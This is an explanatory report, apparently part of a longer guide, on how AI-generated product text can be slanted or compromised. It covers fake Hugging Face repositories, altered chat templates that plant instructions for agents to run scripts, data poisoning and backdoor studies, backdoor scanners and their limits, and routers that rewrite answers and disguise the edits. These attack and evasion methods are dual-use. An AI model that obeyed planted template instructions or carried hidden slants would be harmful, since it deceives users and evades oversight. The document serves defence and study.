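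A criminal can also publish a convincing imitation without a takeover. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which detects and removes personal information in text, as The Hacker News reported. On 7 May the AI security company HiddenLayer found an imitation under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Its description was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). But it included instructions to run an extra file, which on Windows downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The part of the file that fetched the attacker's commands was named as if it checked the download for errors.

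The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these figures were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had machine-generated names in one of two patterns, one of which was a first name and surname followed by three digits. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

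### Chat templates

In the Privacy Filter case, the danger came from a program supplied alongside the model. An attacker can also change what a model writes by editing its chat template, a short program that formats a conversation as the single text the model receives.

Suppose the retailer sends the instruction "Use British spelling" and the request "Describe this 1.7-litre kettle". The template puts a marker before the instruction, another before the request and a third where the model's answer should begin. The model was trained on text in this layout and continues from the last marker. An altered template could also add "Recommend Brand X descaler" to the instructions whenever the request includes the word "kettle". The model's weights would be unchanged, but its input would now include the added instruction, making "Brand X" a much more probable continuation. The retailer's own record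 would contain only the two messages it sent.

Pillar Security (2025), which sells AI security products, demonstrated this attack in July 2025. It used GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers, which stores the template in the same file as the weights. The company found that an attacker could make Hugging Face's website display a clean template while the downloaded file contained an altered one. It reported this to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, and both left users responsible for vetting their downloads.

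Criminals were using altered templates by November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for Malspark, a security site. It found five malicious models, published by two accounts:

- Two models from an account called Mir2k had a Windows spying program attached to the end of the file, where software that runs models never reads. Their templates told the model to start each answer with a command that would unpack and launch the program.
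- Three models from an account called timdedid had templates that reacted to a trigger phrase. They inserted a false system instruction telling AI agents, which can run commands themselves, to download and run a script.

The "victims" in the report's title are the 2,428 downloads that Düzgün counted, and the number of infected computers could be far lower. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that chatting with the Mir2k models was harmless unless the user ran the suggested command. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026) reports that the account uploaded the models in mid-November and altered their templates only on the 26th. Anyone who downloaded a file before then had the hidden program but not the instruction to launch it. Downloads had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed all five models on 29 November, according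 to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (2026).

Five in 3.27 million is a tiny proportion, but it includes only what such a scan can recognise. Düzgün's published tool looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions, so it might miss a template that simply recommends a descaler.

### How such a file could reach a managed service

Both 2026 cases mainly threatened people who run models on their own computers, and the malicious programs worked only on Windows. One of these models could write the retailer's kettle texts only if somebody brought it into a managed service and connected the retailer's application to it.

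The most likely way is a careless import, in which an employee looking for a smaller or less restricted version of a model downloads a stranger's copy, converts it if necessary and imports it into Bedrock. The conversion would remove a program hidden at the end of the file, because Bedrock requires weights in the Safetensors format, whose loading software rejects files with extra data at the end. But an altered template could survive, because models in this format also have a template, usually in a separate file, and AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* explains how to include a custom one in an import.

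A bad model could also enter through a platform's catalogue. Microsoft and Hugging Face choose candidates for their joint collection partly by popularity on Hugging Face, which the criminals behind the false Privacy Filter apparently faked. The companies then inspect each repository for executable code, so they would probably have rejected that model. They don't mention chat templates in their published description of the screening. Microsoft says it scans its highest-visibility models for malware, backdoors and signs of tampering, and marks the scanned models in the catalogue, but warns that no scan can detect everything.

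### Fixing the files

The first defence is to request files by content hash instead of by name alone. A content hash is a digital fingerprint, like the one suggested earlier for prompts, that changes if a single character of the file does. Every saved state of a Hugging Face repository has an identifier of this kind. If the retailer's software requests Hearth/product-writer without one, it gets the latest files, much as an alias leads to the latest version of a model. If it includes the identifier, a practice called pinning, it gets either the files the retailer tested or an error message, even if a stranger has taken over the name.

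The pin has to cover the whole repository, because a hash of the weights alone will still match after someone alters a template stored in a separate file. As with prompts, the retailer should store the approved hash separately, since someone who breaks into Hugging Face could change the hash displayed there. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, according to Хакер's *Hugging Face взломали с помощью автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed any public models.

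The second defence is to scan the files, read the template, and then copy the files to storage the retailer controls. Pillar Security points out that anyone who reads a template can spot added conditions, although few people treat templates as code that needs a security review. Only one or two employees should be able to write to this storage, and every import should come from it. The retailer then no longer depends on Hearth keeping its account. The retailer should check the hash again just before importing, in case someone has changed the files since the first check.

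### What a signature proves

A hash confirms that a file hasn't changed since the retailer first recorded it, but the first copy may already have come from an impostor. A digital signature addresses this problem. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It works in three steps:

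1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
3. The retailer recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature.

If the publisher includes the template among the signed files, the check will fail when anyone alters the template. The retailer must also specify whose signature it expects, since an impostor can produce a valid signature in their own name. IBM therefore gives the expected signer's email address in its instructions for verifying its models, though it still calls model signing experimental. NVIDIA marks signed models in its catalogue. If a publisher doesn't sign a model, the retailer can rely only on hashes and its own judgement about the source.

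| Problem | Pinned hash | Signature from the expected publisher |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger takes over a deleted author's name | Blocks the new files | Blocks the new files |
| Someone alters the template in the retailer's store | Detects the change | Detects the change |
| The retailer chooses an impostor's copy at the start | No help | Detects the wrong publisher |
| The publisher releases a model with a hidden slant | No help | No help |

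The last row is the main limit of signing. A signature proves who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves well. HiddenLayer gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. A publisher can likewise sign weights that contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A signature also can't show that a remote server is running the signed files.

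### Alerts on imports

An intruder with a stolen login could bypass these checks by importing their own model. In Bedrock, this leaves an entry in CloudTrail, the log that also records edits to prompts. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, describes a ready-made alert for this in *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered*. Every five minutes, the alert searches the log for successful imports or deployments of custom models and for new endpoints running models from AWS's marketplace.

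Whoever receives the alert should find out who made the change, whether anyone had approved it and whether the files came from storage the company owns. They should then check whether any application has started using the new model. Most alerts will be harmless, because teams routinely import models. Elastic also recommends allowing only approved roles to import models, which would make an unexpected import easier to recognise.

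The alert is less useful if an intruder replaces the files in the retailer's store the night before a planned import. The import will still have the name of the right employee, an approval and the correct storage location. Unless the retailer has turned on CloudTrail's records of stored files, the final hash check may be the only way to detect the replacement.

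## Models trained to slant what they write

A hidden slant gets into a model's weights through training, and a signature can't rule it out. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, software runs through a huge collection of text and adjusts the weights to make each next token more probable. Fine-tuning then does the same with a smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good answers. Training adjusts the weights in the same way whether an example is legitimate or planted.

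Suppose someone adds a few hundred requests for kettle descriptions to a model's fine-tuning data, each with an answer that recommends Brand X descaler. Researchers call this data poisoning. After training, the model is more likely to mention Brand X when it writes about kettles. The change consists of small shifts in a great many of the model's weights, so there is no line of text to find, as there would be in an edited system prompt or chat template.

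Planted examples create a backdoor if they share a trigger, such as a phrase or a topic, and the rest of the data is normal. Poisoning can also shift a model's answers for everybody, without a trigger.

### Where an outsider could plant examples

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the web, where anyone can write. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left under a web page would end up in a training collection. They simulated the comments to avoid spamming real sites. Of 181,857 pages in a recent web crawl, 3.4% had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the collection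 would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which software could do. Advertisements did not work, because their content is missing from the text that crawlers save. The filters came from an openly documented training collection, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

Fine-tuning data is a smaller target. An attacker might publish a useful-looking set of examples that a developer adopts, or work for a company that writes examples under contract. Some developers also train on users' ratings of answers, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack through those ratings. If the household goods retailer fine-tunes a hosted model on its own past product texts, the slant could come from someone it hired, such as a freelancer who wrote 300 of those texts and favoured one brand in all of them.

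An attacker can also take a finished open model, train it further and publish the result. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration called PoisonGPT as evidence that this is feasible. Because the attacker controls the whole training run, they don't have to hide anything from a developer. They must still get the model into a managed service, through the careless import or the catalogue entry described earlier.

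### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning until then. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text is about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the clean ones. They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

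The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared, an effect that is harmless and easy to measure. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

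Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, yet the effect was much the same. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, so the number of documents needed would grow with the size of the model. For the 13-billion-weight model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger training collection gives no protection and even helps the attacker, because it draws on more pages where someone could plant text.

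In smaller tests, the success of a backdoor that switched a model from English to German also depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

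The experiment did not show that 250 documents can subtly slant content, because it produced gibberish, which the retailer's quality check would stop on the first page. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also didn't give the pretrained models the later training that turns a commercial model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They state that they have not demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish.

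A fixed number of poisoned examples may not be enough for every kind of poisoning, either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) steered the sentiments of GPT-4.1 and several open models, and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number.

### Virtual Prompt Injection

Research on steering a model's opinions is older than the 250-document experiment. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), Yan, Yadav and colleagues trained a model to respond as if a request included an extra instruction that nobody had sent. If the hidden instruction is "Describe Joe Biden negatively", the model gives a negative analysis when asked to analyse Biden's health care plan, but answers requests about other subjects normally.

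They used Alpaca, an early open model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They replaced 520 of these, or 1%, with examples about one topic whose answers had the desired slant. Then they gave the model 200 new requests about the topic and had ChatGPT rate the tone of the answers. For comparison, they openly instructed an unpoisoned Alpaca to be more negative.

| Topic | Negative answers, unpoisoned | Unpoisoned, openly told to be negative | Poisoned |
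|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

Poisoning thus worked better than an open instruction, at least on a model that followed instructions poorly. Far fewer examples still had a large effect. With 52 poisoned examples, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were.

The quality of answers to general requests hardly changed, but it fell on the poisoned topic. When that topic was Biden, GPT-4's average rating of the answers dropped from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. But Yan and colleagues found that the answers were so fluent that people would have trouble recognising the bias without consulting other sources.

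They suspect that OpenAI was the easiest topic because the pretraining data contained little about it, but a long public debate about abortion. If they are right, it would be easier to train a model to promote a little-known descaler brand than to disparage a famous one.

The best defence was to clean the data before training by having ChatGPT rate the examples and removing the poor ones. This stopped several of the attacks and weakened others. Asking the poisoned model to avoid bias barely changed its opinions. The same request helped more with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers also poisoned through OpenAI's interface. It cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for the unpoisoned model. The retailer therefore can't rely on a system prompt that asks for neutrality.

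### Later experiments with brands

Later researchers moved from politicians to products. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted preferences between competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, during pretraining. The preferences needed no trigger, so they could affect every user. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), the phrase "fast food" made a model recommend a chosen chain, such as McDonald's. The poisoned model in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) inserted mentions of NordVPN, a privacy service, into its answers. It had learned to do this from training material on organic chemistry, so searching the training data for texts about online privacy would not have found the source. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks of this kind, in which a model has to insert chosen names, places, animals or years into texts of 100 to 1,000 words, the shortest of which are about as long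 as a product description.

Fine-tuning on clean examples can weaken a planted preference. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rivals such as Citroën and Renault in the pretraining data of small models, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far larger and go through much more fine-tuning, so a preference planted in web comments might fade almost completely. A preference planted during fine-tuning might fade less, because less clean training follows it.

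### Silent Branding: logos without a trigger

Image models can learn to add a logo that nobody asked for. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the attacker blends a logo into the pictures of an attractive training set, for example on a backpack or a mug, leaves the captions unchanged and shares the set online. When someone downloads the set and fine-tunes an image model on it, the model learns the logo as a normal part of an image because it recurs in so many pictures.

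The researchers tested this on SDXL, a widely used open image model, with eight invented logos. They used one set of high-quality general pictures and one set of tarot cards that was chosen to teach an artistic style. None of the later requests mentioned a logo.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Generated images with the logo, general set | Generated images with the logo, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
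| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

These shares are far larger than those in the text experiments. An attacker could hardly reach them in the pretraining data of a commercial model, but could in a small dataset that an agency downloads to teach a model a house style. A much smaller share was enough when the attack used a trigger. When the logo appeared only on backpacks, in 5% of the training pictures, it turned up in 48.5% of the images generated for backpack requests.

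Picture quality and the match between image and request hardly suffered. Participants who looked through 25 altered and 25 original training pictures rejected few of the altered ones, and GPT-4o, used as an automatic checker, rejected them only slightly more often than the originals. GPT-4o was better at detecting the alterations when Jang and colleagues asked it about several pictures at once, because it could then pick out the repeated shape. An agency can likewise compare 100 of its generated images side by side and look for a repeated mark. Models that the researchers trained on the poisoned model's images also produced the logo, which is another reason to check.

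Scanning incoming requests is less promising. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) planted backdoors in image-generating models by poisoning as little as 1% of the data. In its tests, several prompt scanners flagged almost none of the requests in which the trigger was an ordinary word, though one scanner flagged 70% of those that used look-alike characters.

### No documented attack on a commercial model

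In all of these studies, the researchers poisoned the models themselves, and none of the studies documents an attacker poisoning a commercial hosted model. The closest cases are the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, which were commercial models, but the poisoning affected only the researchers' own versions. Ryu and colleagues note that work on poisoning often assumes an attacker with inside access, which may be one reason poisoning has stayed mostly in laboratories. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because a successful backdoor is hard to notice and few people can examine a commercial model's weights.

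### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers and customers usually evaluate a model on a sample of typical requests. If the trigger is an odd phrase that only the attacker knows, the sample will almost certainly not contain it, and the model will score as well as a clean one. Later safety training may not remove the backdoor. In an earlier Anthropic study, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind made them harder to detect.

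An attacker who wants free advertising for a descaler, however, needs a common trigger, such as the word "kettle", because a secret phrase that no customer types would never activate the backdoor. The retailer then activates it hundreds of times a week without knowing, and the slant should be visible in brand counts across many texts. A rare trigger suits an attacker who can get the phrase into a request at a chosen moment, perhaps through a supplier's product data.

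### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

In February 2026 Microsoft presented a method for finding backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe it, the scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's request and lets it continue the text, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that poisoned them, often including the trigger.
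2. It collects strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten highest-ranked strings and checks whether any of them greatly changes the answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. A trigger's tokens have unusually little influence on the rest of the request. The second is that the model's usual answer becomes improbable. The third is a drop in entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are and is calculated as −Σ *p* log *p*. The probabilities in the kettle example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, have an entropy of 0.90. If a trigger changed them to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy would fall to 0.11.

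The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six that wrote insecure code when a certain date appeared. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

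Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner's main limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that customers reach only over a network. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, but slanted product text is worded differently every time. The researchers built the fourth step's measures for fixed sentences and insecure code, so the retailer would need a new measure to find a preference for a descaler.

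Backdoors that respond to a topic or a meaning may also leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise of the first step on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. The test covered one model and used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it is stronger evidence against the premise than against the whole scanner. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues described trying to identify triggers based on meaning when they already knew the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

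A newer method, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), looks for the trigger in the model's weights without running the model. The paper reports that the method identified part of the trigger for all 14 backdoors tested in two small models. It found neither of two triggers when the attacker knew the method and trained the model to evade it.

### What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

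Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, can contain backdoors that are undetectable even in principle. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it take any rejected application, change a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount, and get it approved.

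In their first result, the altered details carry a digital signature that the model has been built to recognise and that only the holder of the key can produce. Someone who can send requests to both the original model and the backdoored one can't find an input on which they differ in any feasible amount of time. This holds for any classifier, provided that nobody can forge the signatures. Someone who reads the weights may still be able to detect the backdoor.

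The second result holds even when people can read everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models, such as networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest company runs the normal training procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Some of these problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

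Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable, and the second doesn't extend to large language models. In both, the attacker trains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that an attacker who only poisons the data could plant an undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods can often detect poisoned examples.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that doubt justified for a common kind of poisoning, in which the attacker's rule enters training only through the answers attached to the examples. If 500 such examples teach a model when to misbehave, with an error rate of 2%, a defender with 500 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. The attacker therefore can't teach a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion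 weights, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

The two papers are compatible because a malicious trainer can tamper with the weights or the random numbers, which someone who only plants training examples can't do. But Kaneko's defender needs access to the model and a supply of requests known to trigger the backdoor, which a customer who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such requests hard to find.

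### Who can run which check

When the weights are hidden, most of these checks are out of the retailer's reach.

| Check | What it requires | Who can run it on a model with hidden weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training examples | The training data | The developer; the retailer for examples it supplies itself |
| Microsoft's scanner, or reading triggers from the weights | The model's files | The developer, or a host with access to the files |
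| Reconstructing the trigger rule | The model's files and many requests that set off the backdoor | The developer, usually after an incident |
| Comparing large sets of answers | Requests and answers | Anyone, including the retailer |

The retailer can download an open-weight model and have a specialist scan it before choosing a host, though the result may not apply to the host's copy. If the model is closed, the retailer can ask the developer whether it scans for backdoors and how it screens its training data, but can't verify the answers.

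If the retailer fine-tunes a hosted model, it has more control because it holds the training examples. Before uploading them, it can count how often each brand appears and check who wrote them. Afterwards, it can have the original and fine-tuned models describe the same 1,000 products. If Brand X appears in 20 texts from the original and 90 from the fine-tuned version, the retailer's examples are the first place to look for the cause.

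If the retailer hasn't fine-tuned a model, the best available comparison is with models from other developers. If the model mentions a brand far more often than other models do, that deserves a closer look, although the brand may simply have been popular in the model's training text.

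## Routers between customer and model: altered answers and the LiteLLM compromise

Somebody can change a model's kettle text on its way to the retailer even if the model has clean weights, the right prompt and working filters. The router is the easiest place to do this because every request and answer passes through it in readable form.

A router lets a company keep working when a provider is down, spread traffic over several providers and record what each team spends. It also keeps the company's provider keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer, in one place. In countries where a developer restricts access to its models, a router may be the only practical way to reach them. LiteLLM is a program that a company installs on its own servers, while OpenRouter is a commercial service.

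### Why encryption does not help

TLS, the encryption that web browsers use for secure sites, protects data between two computers. If the retailer connects directly to a provider, those two computers belong to the retailer and the provider. With a router in between, a request for a kettle text takes four steps:

1. The retailer's software opens an encrypted connection to the router and sends the request.
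2. The router decrypts the request, because it needs the model's name to know where to send it.
3. The router opens a second encrypted connection, to the provider, and forwards the request.
4. The provider's answer returns over the second connection. The router decrypts it, encrypts it again and passes it to the retailer over the first.

The router's operator can read and edit everything without breaking any encryption, because the retailer entered the router's address as its endpoint. A stranger on the network sees only scrambled data. TLS certificates prove that the retailer has reached the right router, but not that the router passed the answer on unchanged.

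Routers can also buy access from other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) repeats an example in which a developer buys access from a reseller. The reseller uses an aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to a company that hosts the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but all four companies can read and change the traffic.

### The 428-router study

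In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for routers that abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from shops built with Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

The researchers opened an account with each router and connected an AI agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious software can do no harm. They gave the agent realistic programming tasks. A model directs an agent through tool calls, which are structured outputs that tell the customer's software to run a command or use a function. The researchers ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, changed files and new processes. A second AI agent reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers also placed bait in the traffic, including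 AWS login details and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

Nine routers, one paid and eight free, replaced a command or the name of a software package with one an attacker controlled. Seventeen free routers received AWS login details that somebody later used. The operator of one free router, or somebody with access to its traffic, emptied a wallet that held less than $50.

The finding about AWS logins is less certain than the one about commands. As *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out, the later use of a login doesn't show who stole it. If the router forwarded the request through three others, any of them could have leaked the login.

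Two of the nine routers hid their tampering. One did not tamper during the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only in Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent could run commands without asking a person. Liu and colleagues may have missed routers that tamper only under conditions their tests did not create.

Nine in 428 is about 2%, but this rate doesn't describe established commercial gateways. The researchers sampled the cheap end of the market, where many sellers are anonymous, and most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. They left out routers that companies run for themselves and didn't test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. The sample of paid routers is also too small to give a reliable rate, since one in 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

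A trustworthy router can still forward traffic to an unsafe one. In a separate experiment, the researchers set up poorly secured routers as decoys, which received about 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic. This traffic included 99 passwords, keys and other credentials from 440 agent sessions. The users had signed up with another service and couldn't see that their requests reached the decoys.

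### Rewriting an answer and hiding the seam

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a router could alter a model's answer without the edit standing out from the text around it. They ran new-api, a widely used open-source router, on their own equipment and programmed it to change one field of the answer after the model had finished. They used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

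In the most realistic test, agents fixed bugs in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. In one case, the model correctly wrote code that neutralised dangerous text typed by a visitor. The router changed one function name in that code, so the website would display the text unchanged. The program still passed its public tests, which didn't check for that weakness, and the agent reported success.

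| Test | What the router achieved |
|---|---|
| Django bug fixes, 60 runs | 69.0% failed a hidden security check, compared with 10.5% without tampering |
| APPS, a set of programming exercises | 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness |
| Agent Security Bench, simulated office and professional tasks | The agent took the attacker's action in 89.1% of tasks |
| AgentDojo, simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking | The agent took the attacker's action in 72.5% of cases |

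The Django figure needs some care because only 51.7% of the altered runs passed the public tests, so at most that share could have both passed and hidden a flaw. The APPS figure also leaves out solutions that failed the public tests. Across all the exercises, the attack succeeded in 72.6%.

To hide the edit, the router can send the altered answer back to the same model with instructions to improve the wording but keep the attacker's change. For example, if the router adds Brand X descaler to a retailer's text about a kettle, the model rewrites the text around the brand. The retailer then receives smooth prose written by the model it paid for.

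This can defeat a statistical test that compares a set of answers with known samples from the model, because the test checks whether the right model wrote the text, and it did. But it worked only some of the time. The test was set to flag about 5% of honest runs, and it flagged 54.2% of runs with reworded answers and 90.0% of runs where the router had altered the request instead. Luo and colleagues call reworded answers statistically indistinguishable from honest ones, which overstates their own results.

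Rewording also costs money because it requires another call to the model, which roughly doubles the tokens used for that answer. If the router uses the retailer's own provider account, the extra tokens appear on the retailer's bill.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, describe a subtler disguise. The router runs the model twice in parallel, once with the attacker's instruction and once without, and mixes the two sets of probabilities for each next token:

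*p* = α × *p*(with the instruction) + (1 − α) × *p*(without it)

If "Brand" has a next-token probability of 0.80 in the first run and 0.02 in the second, and α is 0.5, its mixed probability is 0.41. The brand becomes much more likely, while the rest of the text stays close to what the model would normally write. The router can only do this if the service returns the model's next-token probabilities, and some services don't. Fu and colleagues tested this method and three simpler ones on four coding agents, using 400 malicious commands. Without extra protection, the agents stopped none of the attacks.

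### What carries over to published text

All three studies concern agents and code. A router has the same access to product descriptions, but the studies' success rates don't apply to them. Those rates measure how often software ran an altered command, whereas the retailer's texts go through a quality check before publication.

Liu and colleagues counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a command or a package name. A router that added a brand name to ordinary prose would have counted as honest, so the study does not show whether such routers exist.

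The hidden triggers matter for text too. A router that starts tampering only after 50 requests will pass if the retailer tests it with 20 descriptions. An operator could also alter only texts about kettles, or only one text in a hundred.

Theft is a smaller problem in this kind of work, because a request for a kettle's product description shouldn't contain an AWS password. But it might contain details of an unreleased product, which the router's operator could read. If the retailer lets an agent publish pages by itself, the results for agents apply much more directly.

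### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

A retailer that installs LiteLLM on its own servers has no outside operator to worry about, but it still has to trust the software. Users usually download LiteLLM from PyPI, the public catalogue of packages for the Python programming language, where it gets about 3 million downloads a day.

The attack began on 19 March 2026, when attackers altered Trivy, a security scanner that many software projects run while they build a new release. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's build process downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, and the altered scanner stole the token that let LiteLLM publish on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

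The attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both were releases of the real package with malicious code added. They reached anyone who requested the newest version and people who installed another program that depends on LiteLLM.

Sources disagree on how long the releases were available. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which reproduces Snyk's account, gives about three hours and puts the block at roughly 13:38 UTC. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads, which may include repeated downloads by the same company's automated systems.

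Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) explains how the malware worked. In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, it ran when an application used the router, but in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. It collected cloud logins, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. It also copied environment variables, the settings where companies often keep their model providers' keys. It encrypted all this and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Then it installed a program that regularly checked for more software to download and run.

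A bug in the malware exposed the attack. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on much longer.

### Stolen keys and altered answers

None of these accounts reports that the attackers altered a model's answers. A thief with a stolen provider key can send their own requests at the retailer's expense, but the retailer's kettle texts still come from the same model over the same connections.

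A stolen cloud login is more dangerous for content. If it has permission to edit prompts or guardrails in Bedrock, the thief can add a backlink to the retailer's template. The attackers could also have used the malware to alter answers directly, since it ran on machines that handled them and could download more software.

Victims therefore need to do more than remove the bad version. Datadog Security Labs advises them to replace every key and password the affected machine could reach, and to rebuild critical systems from clean copies. The retailer should also compare its prompts and guardrails with the approved versions, in case somebody used a stolen login to change them before the login was replaced.

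### A second compromise, with a valid signature

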